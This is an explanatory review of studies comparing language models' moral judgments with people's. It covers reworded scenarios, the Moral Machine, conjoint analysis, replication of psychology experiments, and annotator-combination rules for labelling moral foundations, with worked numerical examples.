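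Some of the drop was to be expected because people's ratings of the new sentences vary less, which lowers a correlation even when the errors stay the same size. But the errors also grew. GPT-4o-mini was off by an average of 2.8 points on the new sentences, three times as much as on the originals.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise to similar-looking text, whether or not its meaning is similar. This describes the two OpenAI models well, but the evidence is weaker for Llama and Centaur. Llama's ratings of the original and reworded versions correlated at 0.80 and Centaur's at 0.83, compared with 0.54 for people. The differences from people were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. However, a second test did find that the new wording affected these models and people differently.

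### Are the reworded sentences too strange?

Some of the new sentences are absurd. In one, a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, someone offers to help a neighbour paint his dog. A model that reads "shave" as a misspelling of "shame" may be doing what chatbot users usually want, which is to overlook their typing errors. Schröder and colleagues anticipated this problem and told both the participants and the models that some words or behaviours might seem bizarre and that "these are not errors". A model might still fail to follow that instruction, which would be a different fault from not understanding the sentence.

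Strangeness can't explain all the failures, though. Killing rats, running in a marathon and campaigning for the release of guilty prisoners are not strange, and GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the last two hardly changed. Psychologists make changes like "wrongfully" to "rightfully" in experiments, where they alter one detail to measure its effect.

Individual ratings varied more for the new sentences than for the originals, with the standard deviation rising from about 1.6 to 2.2 points. Some participants may have skimmed the sentences. Helping a man in a wheelchair "into" a busy intersection got an average rating of 1.76, on the ethical side of the scale, perhaps because many people misread "into" as "across". Each average comes from nearly 190 people, though, so random noise is not a serious problem.

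I think the experiment shows that a model can have a high correlation on familiar scenarios and still predict poorly when a detail changes. It doesn't show how well models would predict ratings of typical new scenarios, because Schröder and colleagues wrote the sentences to expose a particular weakness.

The four models are also old. Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that larger models make fewer mistakes with negations and opposites, and stronger models may well account for the elder only getting a shave. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with 2026 models.

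*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) reports a test with the opposite design, which changed the wording but kept the meaning. The researchers described 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral, and wrote four versions of each with an increasing number of grammatical errors. About 41 people rated each sentence on a scale from −10 to 10. For one action, they gave the version with the most errors, "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes", an average of 8.66, compared with 9.05 for the correct version.

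The models' moral ratings were just as steady. The ratings from GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model from March 2026, correlated at 0.99 with the human moral ratings and only 0.05 with the human ratings of grammar. Older open-weight models, which anyone can download, did nearly as well, with correlations of 0.91 or more with the moral ratings. But these results don't answer Schröder and colleagues' objection, because a model that ignores small changes in wording will do badly when those changes matter, even if it does well when they don't.

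Cho and colleagues did find that, in some open-weight models, the moral content of a sentence influenced the rating of its grammar. For example, Qwen2.5-7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water. People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost unrelated. When Cho and colleagues reversed the internal signal that tracked moral value in this model, its grammar ratings came closer to people's.

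Cho and colleagues report a similar effect on price, including in GPT-5.4 nano. The models rated the economic value of sentences that mentioned an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or expensive watch, and gave higher values when the act was good. This evidence is weaker than the grammar results, because the instructions asked for the value of the sentence, and saving a life arguably has economic value. The study also compared the models' answers with shop prices rather than people's estimates, which may have a similar bias. The grammar results are still a concern for researchers who want a model to rate several qualities of the same act, because the moral rating may affect the others.

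### Whether models can replace participants

*AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) replies to Dillion and colleagues that moral psychology can't do without human subjects. As Schröder and colleagues summarise the argument, a model might match people in almost every study, but a researcher couldn't know whether a new study was one of the exceptions without collecting human answers, and those would make the model's answers unnecessary.

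Checking a model's ratings takes less human data than replacing them. If a researcher has 500 new sentences, people could rate a random 50, and close agreement on those would be good evidence that the model's average error is also low on the other 450. This works less well for an experiment that depends on one contrast, such as whether the prisoners are guilty, because a model can be accurate on average and still miss that contrast. The researcher would then need human ratings of the sentences being contrasted.

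Schröder and colleagues also cite a mathematical proof by van Rooij and colleagues that it is computationally infeasible to find, from observations alone, a model that responds as people do to every possible input. If the proof is right, a model will always fail on some inputs. The proof doesn't establish how common those inputs are or whether they matter to psychologists, so it is a much weaker objection to using models for a limited range of questions.

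Collecting more answers from the same model doesn't help either. Wu and Dreher point out that these are repeated samples from one system, not additional independent respondents. A thousand answers from GPT-4o-mini would give a very precise estimate of its average answer about the beard, but that estimate would still be about four points from the human average.

A model that matches people's judgments may not match their reasons. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared people with frontier and open models on 500 items based on ETHICS, an established set of moral test questions. The models often agreed with the majority of people, but even when their verdicts matched, they differed systematically from people in how often they appealed to grounds such as harm, respect and promise-keeping. Wu and Dreher found a similar mismatch in the motives that models attribute to a whistleblower.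 Psychologists therefore can't use a model's matching ratings to infer why people judge as they do.

### What a high correlation is good for

Schröder and colleagues oppose using models as participants, but like Dillion and colleagues, they accept them for brainstorming and for piloting, which means trying out materials before the main study. Suppose a researcher has written 200 descriptions of acts and can afford human ratings for only 60. A model could remove the acts that are obviously on the wrong side of the scale and flag pairs that were supposed to be equally bad but that it rates very differently. People would then rate the remaining acts, so a mistake by the model would waste some good material but wouldn't end up in the results.

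Models are less useful for deciding how many people to recruit. That decision depends on the size of the expected effect relative to how much people's answers vary, and models tend to get both wrong. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight psychology studies with four models of that year. Even when the models' answers correlated highly with people's, the models tended to exaggerate the effects, partly because their answers varied less.

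Suppose, for example, that people's ratings of two versions of a story differ by 0.5 points on average, and that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. By a common rule of thumb, a study needs about 144 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a model doubles the difference and halves the standard deviation, the same rule gives 9 people per group. A researcher who relied on the model would run a study that was far too small.

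Dillion and colleagues also suggest using models to corroborate results after researchers have collected human data. They would give such evidence little weight, with good reason. Models' training text may include published studies or discussions of similar cases, so agreement with a known result may not independently support it.

The same caution applies to claims about the models themselves. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgments of carefully selected scenarios. A model can get an almost perfect correlation on scenarios as clear-cut as the 30 original acts just by telling good from bad.

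## Experiments that measure how much each factor counts

Telling good acts from bad ones doesn't help a model much when every case is a dilemma and the cases differ only in a few details. Conjoint analysis measures how much each detail matters. Researchers describe a case with several features, set each feature at random and collect choices about many versions of the case. They can then infer from the choices which features mattered, without asking participants for their reasons as UniMoral did. The method also works on a language model's choices, so researchers can compare people and models one feature at a time.

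### Inferring weights from choices

The usual measure of a feature's weight is its average marginal component effect. This is how much the probability of a choice changes when that feature changes, averaged over the possible values of the other features.

Take the teacher who has to decide whether to report a student for plagiarism. Suppose the student copied either one page or most of the thesis, and either is or isn't the only carer for a disabled relative. Each teacher sees one of the four versions at random. These are invented shares of teachers who would report the student:

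| | One page copied | Most of the thesis copied | Effect of copying more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a carer | 50% | 90% | +40 points |
| Carer | 20% | 80% | +60 points |
| Effect of being a carer | −30 points | −10 points | |

Copying more raises the share by 40 or 60 points, so its average marginal component effect is 0.50. Being a carer lowers the share by 30 or 10 points, so its effect is −0.20. The amount copied therefore counts two and a half times as much as being a carer. Each teacher saw a randomly assigned version, so if there are enough teachers, differences between them are unlikely to explain these effects.

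The averages don't show that being a carer makes three times as much difference when the student copied only one page. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one feature depends on another. A model that produced shares of 45% and 95% for non-carers and 25% and 75% for carers would have the same two average effects as the teachers, but no interaction. An average effect of zero, like an average rating of zero, can also hide strong disagreement.

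### The Moral Machine

The best-known experiment of this kind is the Moral Machine, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. In each scenario, a self-driving car cannot avoid an accident, and the participant decides which of two groups it should spare. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) reports that the experiment collected 40 million decisions from participants in 233 countries, though most of the data came from Western ones. The analysis covers nine features. Six describe the people or animals at risk: their species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three are whether they are crossing legally, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car has to swerve to spare them.

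In an earlier comparison, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) gave written versions of these dilemmas to 52 models, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o1. Most models chose between the two outcomes in 10,000 or 50,000 random scenarios. The table shows some of the average marginal component effects for people and for two families of OpenAI models. Where the text gives two different rounded values for people, the table shows both.

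| Preference | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Larger group over smaller | 0.6 or 0.7 | above 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.3 or 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 or 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fit over overweight people | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Both families gave too much weight to species, legality and pedestrians, and GPT-4 also gave too much weight to the number of lives. GPT-4o gave too little weight to age. Its preference for the young was 0.2, compared with 0.5 for people. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet reversed three human preferences, favouring passengers over pedestrians, overweight people over fit ones, and low-status people over high-status ones.

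Some of the exaggeration may come from comparing one model with a whole population. An effect of 0.6 for species means that people spared the humans about 80% of the time and the pets about 20%. A model that always gave the majority's answer would have an effect of 1.0, which is close to GPT-4's value of above 0.9. But always giving the majority's answer can't explain the low weight on age or the reversed preference on fitness.

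The human average also combines conflicting preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes the human choices with several rankings of the characters instead of one. A ranking that protects vulnerable people accounted for 59% of the comparisons, and one that protects high-status people accounted for 26%. A model that matched the average weight on social status exactly might therefore match neither set of preferences.

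To score a model on all nine features at once, bin Ahmad and Takemoto calculated its distance from people:

distance = √ Σ (model's effect − human effect)²

The January 2024 version of GPT-4 came closest, with a distance of 0.6. The median was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open-weight ones, although open-weight models with more than 10 billion parameters also had a median of 0.9. Newer versions were not reliably closer. The distance rose from 0.8 for Llama 3 to 1.6 for Llama 3.1, both with 8 billion parameters.

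Choosing at random would give every feature an effect of 0, which is a distance of about 1.1 to 1.2 from people's choices, based on the rounded human values. The median open-weight model was therefore no closer to people than random choice, and the median proprietary model was only about a fifth closer. GPT-4 at its best was about half as far from people as random choice. Claude 3 Opus, at 1.2, was about as far away as random choice, but it did not choose randomly. It strongly preferred humans to pets, as people do, but its preferences on other features were the reverse of people's, which offset that agreement.

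The models gave their own choices rather than predicting people's, so their distance from the human average doesn't directly measure how well they predict people. For example, people in the Moral Machine favoured high-status characters by about 0.3. Training a model not to discriminate by status moves its choices away from that average, even if the model could correctly report people's preferences.

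### Are larger models closer to people?

Takemoto's study, from January 2026, compared 75 configurations of models with between 0.27 billion and about 1,000 billion parameters. Some were the same model with and without extended reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before answering. Larger models were closer to people, with a Spearman correlation of −0.73 between size and distance. The relationship roughly followed a power law:

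distance ∝ size^(−0.10)

Making a model ten times larger would multiply the distance by 10^(−0.10), or about 0.79, a 21% reduction. Halving the distance would take a model 2^10, or about 1,000, times larger.

When the fit allows for differences between model families, the estimated distance is about 1.4 at 1 billion parameters, 1.1 at 10 billion, 0.9 at 100 billion and 0.7 at 1,000 billion. By this estimate, models start to do better than a coin flip only at around 5 to 10 billion parameters.

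Model size explained half the variance in the logarithm of distance (R² = 0.50), so it predicts any particular model's distance poorly. The power law is also uncertain. A logarithmic curve explained 47% of the variance in distance, and the two figures are too close to show which curve fits better, especially since they measure variance in different quantities.

Extended reasoning helped small models most. Takemoto's estimates imply that it brought a model with 1 billion parameters about 30% closer to people, compared with about 9% for a model with 100 billion. Release date made no clear difference after accounting for model size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which left little time for a trend to appear.

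Size may not be the cause of the improvement, because larger models usually also get more computing power and more careful training. The sizes of the proprietary models are also outside estimates, since their developers don't publish them. Articles about the Moral Machine report that people prefer to spare humans, larger groups and the young, and a model could apply those findings to any scenario, including ones it hasn't seen. Takemoto argues that models are unlikely to have memorised the answers because the features combine into a vast number of scenarios, but this doesn't rule out their using the published findings.

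### Factors from psychology experiments

The Moral Machine varies who gets hurt, but people also care about how the harm comes about. In *MoCa* (2023), Nie, Zhang and colleagues collected 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers and had experts label the factors in each one. They also gathered 25 yes-or-no answers per story from people. The question was whether someone or something caused an outcome in 144 stories, and whether an act was morally permissible in the other 62.

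In one moral story, a teenager is about to accidentally set off explosives that would bring a building down on a crowd. An explosives expert can stop him only by dropping a cinder block on his head, which will kill him. The labels record that the death is a means of saving the others, that causing it takes personal force, and that it is inevitable, since the teenager would die in the collapse anyway. Seventy-two percent of the people asked found the act permissible.

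Nie and colleagues compared average answers to stories with and without each attribute. The models were from 2023 or earlier:

| What makes a harmful act more acceptable to people | Models with the same tendency |
|---|---|
| The victim would have been harmed anyway | ChatGPT, Claude v1 and GPT-4, all strongly |
| The act doesn't involve personal force | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| The person acting also saves themselves | Claude v1 and some small models |
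| The harm is a side effect and not a means | None clearly |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 leaned the other way on self-preservation and were more likely to permit an act that benefited only others.

The causal stories tested the effect of breaking a norm. In one, a company allows Lauren to use a computer in the mornings and Jane in the afternoons. One morning they both log on, and the computer crashes because it can't handle two users. Of the people asked, 92% said Jane caused the crash. People are generally more likely to single out whoever broke a rule than something that was merely unusual. GPT-4 and Claude v1 had a similar tendency, while ChatGPT gave more weight to unusual events.

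Overall agreement was low. Nie and colleagues sorted the answers into yes, no and ambiguous, where ambiguous meant that between 40% and 60% of people had said yes. GPT-4 had the highest agreement on the moral stories, at 41.9%, but 29 of the 62 stories were ambiguous, so answering "ambiguous" every time would have scored 47%. GPT-4 did better on the 33 clear stories. Given a story where most people permitted the act and one where most didn't, it would rank the two correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

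The estimated weights are less trustworthy than those from the Moral Machine because stories from different experiments differ in many ways besides the labelled factors, and nobody assigned the factors at random across the whole collection. If most stories about inevitable harm also involved larger crowds, the comparison couldn't separate the two effects. Still, Nie and colleagues did separate recognising a factor from weighing it. Given a few examples, an older GPT-3.5 model identified the moral factors correctly 71% of the time, even though its judgments didn't weigh them as people did.

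### When people allow a rule to be broken

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) introduced another early test, MoralExceptQA, which has 148 short cases about making exceptions to three rules: don't jump the queue, don't interfere with other people's property, and don't "cannonball" into the pool at a summer camp. The cases vary who would benefit from breaking the rule, who would be harmed, and whether the act would defeat the rule's purpose.

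The human answers, all from US residents, depended heavily on these details. For example, 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar go to the front of a queue, but only 5% would let someone whose flight leaves in three hours do so. In one version of the pool rule, the purpose is to protect nearby art from splashes. Only 32% would let a child jump who is so small that she makes little noise but still a big splash. Her quietness would presumably count for more in the versions where the rule is meant to prevent noise. To predict such answers, a model has to connect the details of a case with the purpose of the rule.

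Jin and colleagues asked models only whether most people would allow the exception, so 70% and 88% approval counted as the same answer. Most people kept to the rule in 61% of cases overall and in 80% of the property cases, so a model could score fairly well by never making exceptions. The researchers also wrote a prompt that led InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, through reasoning steps based on psychological theories of how people make exceptions. With this prompt, InstructGPT's F1 score was 6.2 points higher than the best existing model's.

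There doesn't seem to be a published run of MoralExceptQA on current models, so the 2022 result says little about what they could do.

### From responsibility to a scarce kidney

More recent models can judge the details of a case as people do and still draw a different conclusion. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested this in August with cases from an earlier study of people. Two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of harmful behaviour, while Patient B drank heavily, smoked, took drugs or ate badly. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. The models included GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both from 2026.

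People and models agreed that Patient B was responsible for the behaviour, with average ratings of 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale. Agreement was easy here because few people would deny that an adult is responsible for smoking. A better sign of agreement is that both people and models held Patient B less responsible for the illness, and for missing out on the kidney, if Patient B had quit after the diagnosis.

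In a related set of cases, Hosseini and colleagues asked who should get the kidney:

| | Gives the kidney to Patient A |
|---|---|
| People | 67.6% |
| Models without extended reasoning | 24.7% |
| Models with extended reasoning | 9.4% |

Most of the remaining people, and nearly all the remaining models, chose to decide at random. The models also rated deciding by Patient B's behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9). Llama 4 Scout, however, almost always chose Patient A. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human pattern, but it gave the kidney to Patient B about 20% of the time, while only 3.2% of people did.

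Patient B's knowledge of the risks also affected the models' answers more than people's. People answered almost the same way whether Patient B knew that the behaviour could damage the kidneys or had no easy way of finding out. The models treated the uninformed patient as much less responsible. Without extended reasoning, they gave the kidney to Patient A 37.4% of the time when Patient B had known the risks, but only 12.6% when Patient B couldn't easily have known.

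Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the models apply a different moral principle rather than overlooking the patient's responsibility. In most of the written reasoning they examined from models that held Patient B highly responsible but still chose a lottery, the models acknowledged that responsibility and then appealed to fairness or equal treatment. Written reasoning doesn't always show what produced an answer, but the unfairness ratings support the same conclusion. The models also still preferred a lottery when it was worded differently, such as "flip a coin".

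The preference may depend on the two patients being otherwise identical. Hosseini and colleagues note that models in an earlier study rarely chose a coin toss in a similar setting. Some models also changed their answers a good deal between medical conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning always chose a lottery for the kidney, but gave a hip replacement to the non-smoker 85% of the time. Smoking had not caused the hip disease but made recovery harder, which gave a medical reason to favour the non-smoker.

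As in the Moral Machine studies, the models were making their own choices, not predicting what people would choose. Anyone who used these choices as simulated survey responses would get the majority view wrong, even after checking that the responsibility ratings matched.

### Main effects and interactions

The largest test of whether models respond to experimental changes as people do covers much more than morality. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with three models, collecting as many answers from each model as each original study had participants. They counted an effect as reproduced if it was statistically significant and in the same direction as in people.

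They looked separately at interactions and at main effects. A main effect is the overall effect of one feature, such as being a carer in the plagiarism example.

| | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects reproduced | 72.7% | 80.6% | 76.2% |
| Interactions reproduced | 45.7% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| Main effects significant in the model but not in people | 67.8% | 79.5% | 82.8% |
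| Difference between group averages, relative to people | +147% | +271% | +234% |
| Standard deviation of answers, relative to people | −45% | −52% | −44% |

The third row shows how often the model produced a significant result when the human study did not. A high reproduction rate can mislead because the models produced significant results most of the time, whether or not people had. Cui and colleagues suggest that models may detect real effects that noise hides in human studies. But a model's answers vary less than people's because they all come from one model, so a significant difference shows only that the model responds to the change being tested.

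Direction is a fairer test, because small variation between answers can't turn a wrong direction into a right one. GPT-4 predicted the right direction for 79.7% of main effects and 61.8% of interactions, compared with 50% for guessing. It was much better at predicting whether a feature raises or lowers people's ratings than at predicting how that effect depends on another feature. Interactions are also harder to reproduce in studies of people, so some of the original interaction findings may be wrong.

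*Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) reports a wider gap in studies of media effects, where 76% of main effects reproduced but only 27% of interactions did. The second figure is rough because there were only 22 interactions.

Cui and colleagues list race, gender and ethics among the topics on which models did worse. Their results support this for race and gender, but not for ethics. In studies involving race, GPT-4 reproduced 41.5% of main effects, compared with 76.8% in other studies. The clearest difference they describe for ethics is that Claude reproduced 76.6% of effects in studies with an ethical element and 82.7% in the rest, which was not a statistically significant difference.

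All three models are now old, and newer work suggests that a single reproduction rate depends too much on the prompt to be reliable. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (September 2026) tested classic psychological effects in nearly 42,000 trials with models acting as agents. Some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, which suggests that the models were drawing on descriptions of the known result. Adding a one-sentence persona could remove, weaken or reverse an effect, depending on the effect.

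## Labelling the values and moral considerations in a text

People who write about a moral question often name their values, so text can show what matters to them more directly than their choices in a conjoint experiment can. For example, the sentence "Respect your elders and follow traditional values that built this nation" appeals to authority, and a model can label it that way without knowing who wrote it.

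Labelling the values a text expresses differs from inferring which ethical principle a person acted on, because the text can state the person's reason. For example, a teacher might write, "Rules are rules, so I reported her." A model given only the fact that the teacher reported the student has to guess the reason, and in UniMoral such guesses may have been little better than chance. Models are much better at labelling, though how much better depends on who decides which labels are correct.

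### How the rule for combining labels changes the score

Researchers usually ask several people to label each text and then combine their answers. Suppose three people read ten comments and say whether each one expresses loyalty. A model finds loyalty only in the two most obvious comments:

| Comments | People who found loyalty | Majority label | Label if one person is enough | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
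| 5 | 0 of 3 | No | No | No |
| 3 | 1 of 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The model gets all ten comments right when judged by the majority labels. If one reader's "yes" is enough, five comments express loyalty, and the model misses the three on which the readers disagreed. Its false negative rate, the share of texts containing a value in which it fails to find that value, rises from 0 to 60%, although its answers are the same.

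Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, avoided both rules by estimating how reliable each annotator was. They used three existing collections of texts that people had labelled with moral foundations:

| Source | Texts | Annotators | Annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter posts | 33,686 | 23, trained | 128,454 |
| Reddit comments | 17,885 | 6, trained | 61,226 |
| News passages | 54,867 | 654 crowd workers | 73,001 |

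Their method is a version of the Dawid-Skene model, which treats the correct label as unknown. From all the annotations together, it estimates how common each label is and how often each annotator makes each kind of error. It then calculates how probable each label is for a given text:

probability of a label ∝ how common the label is × the probability of each annotator's answer if that label is correct

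For example, suppose a fifth of all comments express loyalty. Anna finds 90% of them, while Ben and Carla each find 50%. All three also see loyalty in 10% of the comments that don't express it. If Anna says yes to a comment and the other two say no, the two possibilities compare as follows:

- Loyalty: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.045
- No loyalty: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0648

The probability that the comment expresses loyalty is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0648), or about 41%, whereas a majority vote would have given the label "no".

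### How the models ranked against people

Skorski and Landowska asked Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, all from 2024 or 2025, whether each text expressed each of five moral foundations. They ranked models and people by balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on texts that express a foundation and accuracy on texts that don't. The models typically ranked in the top quarter. GPT-5 mini, which they tested only on the news passages, was about average on authority, loyalty and purity.

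The models and the people made different kinds of errors:

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 19.4% | 52.7% |
| False positive rate (finding a foundation where it is absent) | 16.1% | 10.1% |

The models did less well at deciding whether a text had any moral content. On the Reddit comments, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick were at the 14th percentile, which seems to mean last place, since there were only six human annotators. False positives add up when a single foundation is enough to make a text count as moral. If a model has a false positive rate of 16% on each of five foundations and the errors are independent, it will find moral content in 58% of the texts that have none (1 − 0.84^5).

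People also find it hard to decide whether a text expresses a moral judgment or value at all. In *EMONA* (2024), annotators of news articles agreed less on whether an event involved a moral judgment than on which of ten moral categories it belonged to. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators less than they agreed with each other. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026), a small, specially trained model reached an F1 of only 73 at detecting whether a sentence expressed any of 19 values.

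The rankings probably place the models too high. Skorski and Landowska included each model as an additional annotator, so its answers helped determine the labels they scored it against. Suppose a model that finds 80% of loyal comments, with a false positive rate of 15%, also labels the comment that divided Anna, Ben and Carla as loyal. The probability of loyalty then rises from 41% to 79%, and the model's answer now looks correct. This problem must be worst for the news passages, which averaged only 1.3 human annotations each.

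Skorski and Landowska also asked an independent expert to review some posts in which a model had found much more moral content than people had. The expert sided with the model in most cases. This supports the claim that people miss moral content, but the evidence is one person's opinion of selected posts.

### Are disagreements errors?

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that each text has one correct label and that anyone who answers differently has made an error. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, tried to predict the disagreements instead. They used the same collection of Twitter posts and trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to predict the label that each of the 23 annotators gave. F1, averaged equally over the classes, rose as the model learned more about the annotators:

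- 62.6 when it ignored who the annotator was
- 66.8 when it learned how readily each annotator used each label
- 72.8 when it also learned how each annotator responded to different texts

Much of the disagreement therefore came from consistent differences between annotators, whether in moral outlook or in how they understood the instructions. Learning about the annotators improved predictions more for authority and purity than for care and fairness. The version that best predicted individual labels was the worst at predicting the combined ones, so a high score on combined labels doesn't show that a model can predict what a particular reader will see in a text.

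The choice of rule can even reverse a study's conclusion. For *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025), the same two researchers used the same Twitter and Reddit collections but counted a foundation as present if any annotator had found it. These are Claude Sonnet 4's false negative rates on the Reddit comments in the two studies:

| Foundation | One annotator is enough | Bayesian estimate |
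|---|---|---|
| Authority | 57.3% | 16.5% |
| Care | 31.6% | 5.3% |
| Fairness | 49.3% | 12.3% |
| Loyalty | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Purity | 69.5% | 7.9% |

Skórski and Landowska concluded from the inclusive rule that models systematically overlook moral content, but from the Bayesian estimate that models detect it better than people. Differences between the prompts are unlikely to explain the change in conclusion, because a more elaborate prompt in the study with the inclusive rule lowered the rates for authority and purity only to 45.3% and 60.5%.

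The inclusive rule also favoured fine-tuned models. DeBERTa, a small model that Skórski and Landowska fine-tuned on labels made with that rule, had an average F1 of 58 across the five foundations on Reddit, compared with 46 for Claude Sonnet 4. DeBERTa's average fell to 49 when its training texts came from the other collection, so most of its advantage came from learning how people had labelled the Reddit texts.

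### Obvious and less obvious moral content

Models also label some kinds of text much better than others. Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, compared MoVa, a 2025 method that prompts a general-purpose model, with CHARM, their own fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. The scores below are the probability that a system ranks a text that expresses a foundation above one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5:

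| Type of text | MoVa | CHARM |
|---|---|---|
| Short scenarios, each violating a foundation | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Debate arguments | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Reddit comments | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Twitter posts | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| News articles | 0.68 | 0.83 |

CHARM's lead on the last three is unsurprising, because it had trained on other texts from the same collections. MoVa did almost perfectly on scenarios that psychologists had written to illustrate the foundations, but much worse on news articles, where the moral content is mixed with other material.

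Most tests of moral competence use easier texts, in which someone has already picked out the morally relevant features. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, found this in almost all of the 69 papers it surveyed. Only one paper used a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether a model notices that it needs to know more.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested these skills directly. They asked models and people to advise a character in a short case by doing five things:

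1. List up to five morally relevant features.
2. Divide 100 points among the features according to their importance.
3. Give reasons why each feature matters.
4. Recommend an action.
5. Say what further information would be relevant.

The six models were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3, all since replaced. In each of two experiments, 22 people without philosophical training also answered, and the researchers picked the best human answer to each case. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one for each skill. From these choices, Kilov and colleagues estimated a score β for each model, with the human answers set at 0:

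probability that assessors prefer the model's answer to the human one = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

The first experiment used 12 published cases. In one, a technology reviewer has to decide whether to criticise a product that could harm its users. The case states the possible harm and the drawbacks of speaking out, so a respondent needs little effort to identify the relevant considerations.

For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues prepared 12 new cases with less morally loaded language and more irrelevant detail. In one, Ethan inspects a home for a cat rescue and decides it isn't suitable for a cat. The text mentions the warm weather, a passing train and Ethan's height. It also mentions that the family's three children are thin and have holes in their clothes, but it never uses the word "neglect". A respondent has to notice that the children's welfare may be more important than the cat's.

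The table shows how many of the six models differed significantly from people:

| Skill | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Finding relevant features | 4 better | 3 worse |
| Weighing them | 3 better | 2 worse |
| Giving reasons | 1 better | No difference |
| Reaching a conclusion | 1 better | No difference |
| Noticing missing information | 4 better | 1 better |

The changes were moderate. GPT-4o did best at finding features in the published cases, with a β of 0.33, which means assessors preferred its answer about 58% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst in the new cases, with a β of −0.35, which means assessors preferred its answer about 41% of the time.

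Professional philosophers also answered the new cases, and their answers were not rated significantly better than other people's on any skill. They may still have reasoned better, since the assessors were members of the public who may have valued other qualities. The assessors also often disagreed. On average, about 73% of those who compared the same two answers chose the more popular one, compared with a little over 60% if they had chosen at random.

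Kilov and colleagues attribute the models' decline to having to find the relevant features themselves. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The models may have seen the published cases in training, the human answers came from different people, and most assessors lived in North America in the first experiment and the United Kingdom in the second. Giving models and people the same cases with and without the irrelevant details would be a better test.

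### Why a person's principle is harder to infer

Anyone who labels a text can check the label against the words, whereas an action usually fits several principles, and only the person who acted may know the reason for it. Suppose half of all teachers decide by the rules and half by what is good for most students, and that 90% of the first group and 60% of the second would report a student's plagiarism. Of the teachers who report it, 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%, are following the rules. If a predictor knows only that a teacher reported the plagiarism, it can identify the teacher's principle at most 60% of the time, however capable it is.

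In Machidon's comparison of people and models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88% to 89% of the questions, but not always for the same reasons. In one question, a driver says he doesn't have to pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the toll, while all the models called it morally wrong.

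Machidon also measured how much two annotators' chosen principles overlapped, dividing the number both chose by the number either chose. For everyday wrongs, the overlap averaged 0.35 between models and people and 0.42 among people. For questions about duties and excuses, it was 0.235 and 0.265 respectively. People often chose different principles from one another, so even a model that perfectly imitated one person would often fail to match another.

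The difference between labelling scores and UniMoral's principle scores still exaggerates how much harder inference is than labelling. The labelling studies used much larger models and asked a yes-or-no question about each foundation, while UniMoral's models had to choose among four principles. Labelling can also involve guesswork about the writer. One Reddit comment asked whether the French president, Emmanuel Macron, should "dispose of the Algerian dictator" and noted that France had done little to support the uprisings of 2010 to 2012. No human annotator found moral language in it, but Claude Sonnet 4 found care, fairness and authority, and explained the care label as a concern to protect people from harm. The writer may have had that concern, but the comment doesn't mention it.

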